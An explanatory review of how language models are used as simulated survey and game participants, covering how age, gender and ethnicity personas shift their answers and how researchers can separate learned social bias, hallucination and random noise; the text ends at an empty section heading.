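# How age, gender and ethnicity change the answers of simulated people in language-model studies, and how to tell learned bias from hallucination

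## How language models are used as stand-ins for people

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word or part of a word at a time, following patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. Since about 2022, social scientists have used these models in place of human research subjects. The researcher describes a person to the model (a woman of 70, say), gives it the question or task that a human participant would get, and records the answer as if that person had given it. A model used this way is called a *simulated agent*, and the text describing the person is called a *persona prompt*. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as producing data that researchers can use as if they had collected it from people.

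Simulated people appeal to researchers mostly because recruiting a representative sample of real people is slow and expensive, while a simulated experiment can take minutes. Market researchers are also interested in them, mainly for pretests and pilot studies, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

### From a prompt to a recorded choice

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used a short prompt to simulate people playing the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first studied experimentally in 1982. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders typically reject offers they consider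 unfair.

In one prompt, Ms. Huang has to accept or reject a proposal from Mr. Wagner, who has $10 and offers her $4, keeping $6 for himself. The prompt explains the rules in a few sentences and ends with the unfinished line "Answer: Ms. Huang decides to". Researchers use the model's next word as their data.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before choosing one, so Aher and colleagues could read off the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". As an invented example, suppose these were 0.57 and 0.38, with the remaining 0.05 spread over words that do not answer the question. Dividing each by their sum, 0.95, gives a 60% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of rejection. The researcher would get the same result by running the prompt an unlimited number of times and throwing out the invalid answers. Where the probabilities are not available, the researcher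 runs the prompt about a hundred times and counts the valid answers.

A program then swaps in other names and other offers. Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from US census data, a hundred from each of five racial groups, put "Mr." or "Ms." in front of each, and formed 10,000 pairs of players, with offers from $0 to $10. Much like people, the largest of the five models in this experiment nearly always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, even though some produced a valid "accept" or "reject" about 99% of the time. A valid answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has responded to the task.

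A persona prompt can be as short as "Ms. Huang", a name and title that only hint at ethnicity and gender. Many researchers instead state the attributes outright, as in "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from Anthis and colleagues. An explicit label may steer the model towards text *about* a group, such as a blog post on race, when the researcher wants the kind of text that members of the group write. Names can also mislead, because Americans who read a name they associate with African Americans tend to assume a lower social and economic position, so changing the name may change the simulated person's class as well as ethnicity. More detailed personas reduce the influence of such assumptions, and the longest are transcripts of one- to two-hour interviews with real people.

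### Silicon samples and *Homo silicus*

The practice comes partly from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used records from large American surveys and turned each real participant's record into a short first-person backstory, with facts such as the person's race, age, gender and party. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text, for instance by filling in how the person would vote. The researchers called the set of answers a *silicon sample*, and "silicon sampling" has become the usual name for the method.

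Their argument for it starts from bias. Argyle and colleagues held that a model's biases, such as racism or sexism, vary with the group that the prompt describes, whereas critics had often treated them as uniform across the whole model. The right backstory should therefore bring out the attitudes of that group. They named this property *algorithmic fidelity*. On this view, the same associations that make a model objectionable as a judge of people make it useful as an imitator of them. But the model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns accurate associations.

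Economists arrived at a similar method from theory. *Homo economicus* is the rational decision-maker of economic models. The theorist gives him resources and preferences and works out what he would do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposed treating a language model in the same way, except that the researcher runs the model instead of deducing what it would do. The paper called the model *Homo silicus*. The paper's first draft, from 2023, also used GPT-3.

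In a 1986 survey, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 under six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and with four different new prices, collecting 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning personas always rated the rise to $20 as unfair or worse, right-leaning ones were more lenient, and bigger increases generally got worse ratings. The broad pattern held when the researchers changed the shop and the goods, and even when they had GPT-4 write versions designed to change the result. It was less clear when they translated the question into ten other languages, where liberal personas were slightly more lenient than moderates. Kahneman and colleagues reported little about who their respondents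 were and nothing about their politics, so the experiment shows that personas have a stable effect on the model, but not whether Canadians in 1986 differed in the same way.

Another experiment uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide the money and the other has no say. In the version that Horton and colleagues took from the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, the dictator picks one of two splits, for example 600 for herself and 400 for the other player, or 300 for herself and 700 for the other. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the human subjects and from one another. Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfishness, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total. When given a persona such as "You only care about fairness between players", the models followed it almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues then mixed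 fair, selfish and total-maximising agents in the proportions that best matched the human choices. In a different set of two-stage games, the mixture had about half the squared error of agents without a persona (0.094 against 0.182).

That success depends on personas that state a preference, which "You are a woman" does not. If the agent then divides the money differently, the preference must come from what the model associates with women rather than from the researcher.

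The same gap appears with lotteries. A lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each, and researchers often ask what certain payment a person would consider equivalent to it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) uses this setup as a standard example. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on average, so someone who values it at only $40 is averse to risk. Horton and colleagues gave their agents lotteries together with personas of different mathematical ability. The more capable models often answered with the average value, but under the persona "very bad at math" they overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, as people commonly do. An extensive literature search found no robust result in humans that the models could have copied. Horton and colleagues conclude that the models had learned from countless examples how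 people cope with complicated problems. The models may instead have produced a caricature of someone who is bad at math, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Horton and colleagues themselves hold that results of this kind still need confirmation from human data.

### Probabilities, temperature and assistant training

How large a difference between two agents looks depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with either of them. The model's probabilities come from scores, one for each possible next word. If $z_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its probability is

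$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a number that the researcher can set on many models. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its own unaltered probabilities. Higher values push the answers towards equal chances, lower values favour the front-runner, and at zero the model always gives the most probable answer.

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 55% for Mr. Huang and 45% for Ms. Huang, a hundred runs of each prompt at temperature 1 will produce about ten more acceptances for him than for her. At temperature zero, he accepts every time and she never does. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the temperature-zero results would think that men and women always answered differently.

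A simulated person's answers also depend on how the model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. They then usually turn it into an assistant by training it on human-written examples of good answers and adjusting it towards answers that people would rate highly. The result is an *instruction-tuned*, or tuned, model. Tuning makes a model follow persona prompts much more readily, but it also makes the model helpful, agreeable and well informed, which the person in the persona may not be. In another of their experiments, Aher and colleagues found that most of the people simulated by recent models gave the melting point of aluminium exactly right, a distortion that earlier models did not show. They also point out that removing all gender differences from a model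 would conflict with the aim of simulating people, because the model could not reproduce the differences that psychologists have observed. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares six open models with and without such training.

Tuning has a further effect, on variety. Horton and colleagues had argued that a language model resembles a random number generator more than an average. Train it on millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1, they wrote, and it would return any number in that range about equally often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for just such a number. The answers clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11 where an even spread would give 0.29. Asked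 for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. (The snow-shovel experiment already contained a hint of this: in about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were the same.)

Raising the temperature does not fix this lack of variation. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14. By the formula above, with a gap of 14, the model would give the second answer about once in 1.2 million calls at temperature 1, and about once in 1,100 at temperature 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows. A 70/30 split between the two answers would need a temperature near 17.

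Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models by asking each for answers in stated proportions. They then measured the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to match those proportions. Tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 in a Llama model, 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model and 0.20 to 0.54 in a Qwen model. The random-number picture thus fits base models somewhat better, though they were not reliable either.

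Jang and colleagues tested silicon samples on opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and 57% of the combinations of persona and question gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions. When they instead asked GPT-4o in a single call to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, a method known as *direct estimation*, the distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The model had much of the information about public opinion, but answering as one persona at a time failed to bring it out.

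GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may sample better, but the general problem persists in at least one of them. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of building a sample with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, one much faster than the other, and both diverged meaningfully from the human data. Researchers also have many choices in how they set up a simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and how the answer scales are presented.

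### Attributes that the law protects

Age, gender and ethnicity get special attention among persona details partly because of the law, which restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics. These characteristics are called *protected attributes*, and they vary by jurisdiction.

The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* protects a closed list of nine characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Article 21 of the European Union's *Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2016 text) is open-ended. It prohibits discrimination on any ground and gives a long list of examples, among them age, sex, disability, race, ethnic origin, political opinion, language and property. In the United States, Title VII of the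 Civil Rights Act (in *Title 42* of the federal code) covers only employment and lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A separate law, the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act* of 1967, protects workers and applicants who are 40 or older.

A study that compares simulated people aged 25 and 35 varies an attribute that British law protects but American federal employment law does not protect at those ages. The political personas in the snow-shovel experiment are covered by the European list but not the American one. All these legal texts concern the treatment of real people, so a simulated woman who rejects an offer has not suffered discrimination. Her answer matters legally only if someone uses it to decide how to treat real women.

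Simulated answers may well influence decisions if a company or a ministry takes them as a guide to what women want. In Aher and colleagues' ultimatum games, acceptance rates changed with the titles "Mr." and "Ms.". When a simulated woman chooses differently from a simulated man, the researcher has to explain why. Women and men may really differ in this way, the model may have absorbed a stereotype from its training text, or it may have produced a difference that corresponds to nothing in society.

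## What counts as learned bias and what counts as hallucination

Suppose a researcher finds that simulated women accept a $3 offer in the ultimatum game 20 percentage points more often than simulated men. The researcher used *paired prompts*, identical except for "Ms." and "Mr.", so the difference is an *attribute effect*, the change in the model's answers when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. To explain it, the researcher also needs to know what real people do. If real women accept such offers 5 points more often than real men, the model gets the direction right but exaggerates the difference by 15 points. If real women and men accept equally often, all 20 points are error.

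In symbols, let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the shares of simulated women and men who accept, and $q_w$ and $q_m$ the shares of real women and men. The error in the group difference is

$$E = (p_w - p_m) - (q_w - q_m)$$

An error that affects both groups equally cancels out. If simulated women and simulated men both have acceptance rates 30 percentage points too high, $E$ is zero because the difference between the groups is correct, even though the simulation is badly wrong about each group.

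### Four explanations of an attribute effect

The effect may be a *real group difference that the model reproduces correctly*. The two differences in the formula are then about equal, and neither is zero. *Answering the persona, not the person* summarises a study by Chen and colleagues, who compared simulated answers with those of 67,201 people in 74 countries who had taken the Global Preference Survey, which measures traits such as patience and willingness to take risks. It reports that the models recovered most of the demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural ones. Only human data can establish this explanation, and the match should hold on several questions because a match on one may be luck.

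*Learned social bias* is a systematic distortion of a group's answers that follows associations or preferences the model acquired in training. $E$ stays away from zero however often the researcher repeats the test, and its direction fits an association the researcher could have named beforehand. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, mention models that, when prompted in Arabic, filled in ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where Arab foods, drinks and names would have fitted. Such a bias should appear in more than one task. If a model associates women with caution, its simulated women should be too cautious about lotteries, investments and changing jobs, and a woman's name should have much the same effect as the words "a woman".

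A *reproducible error with no social source* also survives repetition, but it depends on a feature of the prompt that has no social meaning. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on a US Census Bureau survey and found that their responses depended largely on the order and labels of the answer options. For example, models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". Suppose that agents aged 70 choose lottery A more often than agents aged 30. The researcher can test for this error by swapping the labels. If the older agents then prefer the other lottery because it is now labelled A, the age in the prompt has changed how strongly the model favours the letter A, and the result has nothing to do with risk.

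*Random variation* disappears with enough repetition. Two agents that each accept with a probability of exactly 50% will differ by ten or more acceptances in about 18% of experiments with a hundred runs each. With 10,000 runs each, a gap of ten percentage points would practically never occur. (A difference that comes from one particular phrasing is more stubborn. It survives any number of runs and disappears only when the researcher averages over many phrasings.)

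The 20 points in the ultimatum game could contain some of each.

### What hallucination means for an invented person

The word "hallucination" does not correspond exactly to any of the four. Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that it first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. In much current work it means a fluent falsehood. These senses can conflict. If a text says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street and the model replies that he is fictional and has no address, the reply is true but contradicts the text.

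Liu and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should first specify a *reference world* (whatever determines what is true for the task), how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model has a document saying that Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. The answer counts as a hallucination because the claim about the capital is false, while the population claim is unknown.

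Ms. Huang is a simulated person, so no fact about her could make either accepting or rejecting $4 a false answer. But if 60% of simulated women accept and 85% of real women do, the simulated share is wrong. Hallucination, in the sense of a false statement, can therefore apply to the distribution of a simulated group's answers, but usually not to one agent's choice.

Defining hallucination as "content unsupported by the input" has the opposite problem, because it would cover nearly everything a simulated agent does. The prompt doesn't specify what Ms. Huang decides, since the researcher ran the simulation to find out. Contradictions are still easy to identify. If a persona has no children but the agent turns down a gamble because of her daughter's school fees, the agent has contradicted the prompt, regardless of what real women do.

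In a third sense, hallucination is output that is inconsistent with either the input or the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and treats factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 may give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been out of date since the Paris games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A controversial statement is not a hallucination either, as long as some of the training data supports it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factual error in this way.

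By that standard, a stereotype that is common in the training text is not a hallucination. Lamba and colleagues, however, list biased training data among the causes of hallucination. If a simulated old man refuses every lottery because the training text portrays old men that way, his refusal counts as a hallucination under their scheme but not under the first, even though its source is the same under both.

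The narrower definition of hallucination works better for explaining group differences because it separates errors that have a source in training from errors that don't. Under this definition, an answer or group difference is hallucinated if nothing in the prompt, the training data or real behaviour supports it. This is hard to check in practice because developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer what was in it.

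### Filling the gaps in a profile

Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, tested how simulated characters answer questions that their profiles do not settle. They compiled 8,400 multiple-choice questions and long profiles of 65 characters from four television series, including *The Simpsons*. Every question offered the option "There's not enough information to answer this question", which was the right choice whenever the profile left the matter open. The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the ten models answered correctly when playing one character. "Fixed traits" include name, gender and age.

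| Model | Fixed traits, in profile | Fixed traits, not in profile | Social roles, in profile | Social roles, not in profile | Relationships, in profile | Relationships, not in profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 47 | 100 | 59 | 97 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 58 | 56 | 88 | 91 | 31 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64 | 32 | 76 | 18 | 76 | 56 |
| LongChat-7B | 59 | 5 | 76 | 0 | 79 | 6 |

GPT-4 made almost no mistakes when the profile contained the answer, but it almost never picked the "not enough information" option when the profile didn't mention a relationship. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception on social roles, doing better on the unanswerable questions. Xiao and colleagues called the general pattern *simulation hallucination*.

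Xiao and colleagues' main example is Homer Simpson. GPT-3.5 Turbo, playing Homer, gave his religion as Christian, although the profile did not mention religion. They suggest that the model may have inferred this from his being Caucasian. They also point out that models may know some answers from training, and the Simpsons do go to church in the series. The answer could therefore come from a stereotype about white Americans or from a correct memory of the cartoon. To tell these apart, a researcher could change Homer's name, which should weaken the effect of memory, or change only his ethnicity, which should weaken the effect of the stereotype.

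Xiao and colleagues did vary Homer's ethnicity, but they measured how many questions of all kinds the model then got right. LongChat-7B's accuracy fell from 48% to 38% when Homer was made African and to 42% when he was made Middle Eastern. GPT-4's fell from 77% to 75% and 73%, respectively. Each character had about 150 questions, so a two-point drop is about three questions, which could easily be random variation. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the drops come from biases in the training text that many models share. LongChat's larger drop might instead occur because Homer was Caucasian in the original profile, so the altered versions conflict with what the model has read about him.

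These models are from 2023, so their scores are no guide to current ones, but the pressure to fill gaps remains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this pressure arises even if the training text contains no errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate for such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times.

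Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most popular tests give no credit for that. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

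Kalai and colleagues were writing about facts, but their argument seems to apply even more strongly to invented people, about whom the training text contains nothing. The usual experimental set-up adds to the pressure to answer. In the ultimatum game, the researcher discards every answer except "accept" and "reject", so the model cannot decline to answer. It has to rely on whatever it associates with "Ms." and "Huang". If it relies on a stereotype, the answer is a hallucination in the sense that the prompt does not support it, and a learned bias in the sense that its content comes from training.

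### Why repetition does not reveal the source

It would be convenient if biases were stable and hallucinations erratic, because the researcher could then sort them by running each prompt many times. One well-known method does detect hallucinations through their instability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, from identical instructions. The method samples about ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy

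$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is zero. Over 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Measuring entropy works for questions with one right answer. Real women disagree about whether to accept $3, so a good simulation of women should produce varied answers too, and an entropy of zero would be a defect. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these hallucination.

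Hallucinations can also be stable. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked quiz questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put the same questions inside a short introduction, either a child asking for help with a school project or a story about two students called Alice and Bob. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors came with high certainty, by the researchers' measures. Many of these high-certainty errors were the same under both introductions. For a Llama model on one set of questions, the two lists of high-certainty errors overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for errors picked at random. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar share of high-certainty errors, from 9% to 43%.

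The models could produce the right answers, so missing knowledge does not explain the mistakes, and the mistakes recurred too often to be chance. They might come from something in the training text, or from how the model processes an unusual introduction. A persona prompt is a similar kind of introduction. If "You are a 70-year-old woman" changes an answer in the same way a thousand times, the researcher can rule out random variation but still does not know whether the change comes from what the model learned about age and gender.

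Training after the first stage makes the source of an effect even harder to find. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes one account that attributes hallucination partly to training with human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. In Aher and colleagues' experiment, the simulated people who all knew the melting point of aluminium had probably acquired their expertise at this stage. Such training could also change a group difference. If raters mark down answers that make women look timid, tuning might weaken a stereotype from the original text or even reverse it, so that simulated women take more risks than simulated men. A search of the original text would then find the opposite association, but the effect would still be a learned social bias, because the model acquired it in training.

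### Boelaert and colleagues' machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a category beyond social bias in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* They had language models answer survey questionnaires and used the results to judge between three accounts of what the models do. In the first, which the preprint calls "representativity", the models answer much as the people they stand for would. In the second, which it calls "social bias", the models favour the views of particular social groups, usually the dominant ones. The third, *machine bias*, is Boelaert and colleagues' own proposal.

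If the models were representative, their answers to each question would have about the same average and spread as people's. If they were socially biased, their errors would consistently lean toward the same group's views. For example, a model that answered questions about taxes like a well-off graduate would also answer questions about immigration like one. Under machine bias, the answers to each question cluster tightly around the wrong average, and the error changes from question to question without following any group's views.

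Boelaert and colleagues found the third pattern. On each topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, covering only a small region of what the preprint calls "social space", and the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. They conclude that models cannot yet replace people in research on opinions and attitudes, and that critics who worry about social bias are right to be wary but "probably not for the right reasons".

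"Randomly" is the word most open to challenge, because different people write about different subjects. Financial advisers may supply much of the text on pensions, and young men much of the text on video games. A model that absorbed the views of whoever wrote most about each subject would lean towards different groups on different subjects, so no single group would fit all of its answers. That would look like machine bias even though all the errors had a social source. The finding is therefore strong evidence against one dominant group's views shaping all the answers, but much weaker evidence against social bias that changes with the topic. To distinguish this kind of social bias from machine bias, a researcher would have to predict the direction of the error for each topic in advance, based on who writes about it.

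A model's tendency to pick answer "A" is a possible cause with no social content. The opinion listed first varies from question to question, so a model that prefers the first option would lean in different directions on different questions. But this cannot be the full explanation. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, the answers became nearly uniform, and therefore widely spread, once the researchers corrected for order and labels, whereas Boelaert and colleagues found too little spread.

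Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, describe the models' biases as systematic and not random, which seems to contradict Boelaert and colleagues. They gave six models personas that combined age, sex, education, social class and one of four countries, and asked 15 questions from the World Values Survey. In 85 of the 90 comparisons, a model's average differed significantly from the human average. In about 61% of cases, the average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the population's average than the synthetic data was. These results show that the errors are large and reproducible, which Boelaert and colleagues also hold. Ivetta and colleagues did not test whether the errors follow the same social group from question to question, and elsewhere they call the models' biases "unpredictable".

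Machine bias is also mainly a claim about where the answers to a question lie and how widely they spread, so *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) treats it as a problem of distributions. A bias that shifts the answers of simulated women and men equally far in the same direction does not change $E$. The low variance does affect group differences, because it includes much smaller differences between subpopulations than in human data, according to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025). If real women accept an offer 12 points more often than real men, but simulated women accept it only 2 points more often than simulated men, $E$ is −10. Machine bias of this kind can explain why simulated groups resemble each other too closely, but not why they differ too much, as in the ultimatum game at the start, where a real difference of 5 points became a simulated one of 20.

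## Designing a test of one attribute and finding its noise level

To make a simulated agent a woman, a researcher can write "You are a woman", refer to the agent as "she", call her Ms. Huang, give her a life story, or copy the profile of a real survey respondent. Each of these conveys something besides gender, so the measured effect of gender will include the effect of that extra information.

### How the attribute enters the prompt

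A label such as "a 70-year-old woman" is unambiguous, but it makes age and gender the most prominent facts about the agent. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways and put the same questions to seven models. When the user's own message stated the attribute, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. When a name in the system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) conveyed it, the answers differed significantly in only one. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request for a tailored answer. The models were advising users, not role-playing them, but a persona prompt that opens with a label may have the same effect.

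Labels can also hide an effect. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that some auditors avoid mentioning race directly because the mention can trigger safeguards that mask the model's usual behaviour.

A pronoun such as "she" is a less conspicuous way to indicate gender, and it conveys hardly anything else. However, English has no pronouns for age or ethnicity, and a prompt that addresses the agent as "you" can't also refer to the agent as "she".

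Names signal generation as well as class. Weeber and colleagues picked names from North Carolina's voter register, and for some of these names, 90% of the bearers belonged to a single age group. Changing an agent's name from Mildred to Jayden therefore changes its implied age as well as its gender. When Weeber and colleagues chose names to signal age, gender or ethnicity, they balanced the other two attributes but did not control for class.

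The model may also misread a name or fail to connect it with a group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, used surnames common among Black Americans, and a model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess a user's race. With an explicit label, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time. With names typical of Black Americans, the rate was 5% to 11% for Llama-3.1 and 9% to 36% for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. An experiment with names that finds no difference between Black and white agents may therefore only show that the model did not associate the names with race. Asking the model in a separate call what it infers from each name is an easy way to check.

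A life story gives the model more information than a demographic label, but every fact in it is another possible cause of the answer. Changing only the gender in the story does not fully solve this, because a detail such as "left the army to raise two children" suggests a different kind of person when it describes a man than when it describes a woman.

A real respondent's profile at least combines facts that occur together in life, but Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall gain from such profiles in more than 70,000 answers to the American part of the World Values Survey. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. One strong attribute in the profile can also hide the effect of the others. Shor, Kennedy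 and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, compared 18 models with respondents to a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on the respondent's party. If the profile says "Republican", adding "woman" may change little, even in a model whose answers for women and men differ quite a lot when the profile leaves out party.

The format of the prompt affects how stereotyped the output is, even when the attribute stays the same. Lutz and colleagues sampled 47 earlier papers and found three common ways to convey an attribute: a surname with a title, a label, or a category and value such as "gender 'female'". They also found three ways to assign the role: "You are…", "Think of…", or an interview in which the persona states its attributes. They tried all nine combinations on five open models, which wrote self-descriptions for 15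 groups. They measured stereotyping by counting words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models.

The prompt format even changed the language of the answers. OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when the prompt had the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", but practically all of them in English when the prompt used surnames or the interview format.

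On opinion questions, the format mattered less. When the prompt used labels, the interview format reduced the average distance between the best of the five models' answers and real groups' answers from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would have an average distance of 0.25.

Changing the signal can also reverse the direction of a difference. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and labels in 14.8 million template-based prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced significant differences in opposite directions between Black and white users. Changes in the model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same signal, but only at 0.66 between two different signals of the same race, so the choice of signal mattered more than race. Although the models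 were giving advice rather than simulating people's choices, the result is reason enough to test an attribute with at least two kinds of signal and report each separately.

### Paired prompts, random profiles and a neutral prompt

Paired prompts remove most of the variation that has nothing to do with the attribute. Suppose agents with different jobs, towns and incomes have acceptance rates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the rates of the two agents in a pair have a correlation of 0.9. If a woman and a man come from different backgrounds, the difference between their rates has a variance of $2 \times 20^2 = 800$. If they share a background, the variance is $800 \times (1 - 0.9) = 80$. The paired design needs a tenth as many backgrounds for the same precision.

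A single pair has only one background, though, and the effect may differ between a retired farmer and a young lawyer. An alternative is to draw every attribute at random for each agent. A thousand random profiles include about 500 women and 500 men, and the same profiles can be used to test age, ethnicity and any other attribute. Some of the profiles will be implausible, such as a 19-year-old retired judge. Copying real people's profiles avoids this problem, but then the attributes are correlated. If nearly everyone over 70 in the sample is white, the effects of age and ethnicity cannot be separated.

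*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) combines the two designs. It starts from a card with many attributes, changes a single field, and has the model fill in a 68-item questionnaire for each version. With many cards, the researcher gets the precision of paired comparisons and a variety of backgrounds.

But none of these designs keeps everything else the same, because the researcher controls only the text. The model may fill in what the text leaves out, and do so differently for each version. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that when the researcher varies a product's price, this can make the simulated demand implausible. Horton and colleagues point out that human participants also make assumptions about what an experiment leaves unsaid.

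In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only an agent's attitude to risk and asked it to make unrelated choices, such as between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. The attitude to risk shifted these choices in all 13 models. In five of the models, they then added that the agent had no preference about colour. The choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Only a stated preference for one of the colours stopped the shift. In a simulated investment decision, colour labels on the fund brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points, although the funds' returns were the same.

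If the prompt changes an agent's age from 30 to 70, the agent's implied income and health may change too. Real 70-year-olds differ from 30-year-olds in these respects, so a comparison with real age groups should include such differences. Someone who wants the effect of age alone has to state the same income and health in both prompts. Gui and Toubia warn that details stated this way become artificially prominent in the simulated decision. They got better results from every model they tested when they told it how the experiment worked. For age or gender, this could create another problem, because a model told that the researcher is varying gender may avoid showing any difference.

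A third prompt without the attribute shows which of the two paired prompts changed the answers. Suppose 70% of simulated women and 50% of simulated men accept an offer. If 51% of agents without a gender accept, almost all of the effect comes from the word "woman". The neutral prompt should still describe somebody ("You are a person"), because having a persona at all can change the answers. Weeber and colleagues found that adding any persona cue lowered accuracy by up to seven points on a set of posts asking who was at fault in a quarrel.

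A model may assume a race even when the prompt doesn't mention one. When given no hint of race, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 guessed that nearly every user in Tonneau and colleagues' data was white, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". With the first two models, a "white" prompt would probably produce almost the same answers as the neutral one, so the whole difference between the "white" and "Black" answers would seem to come from the word "Black".

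### Measuring the effect

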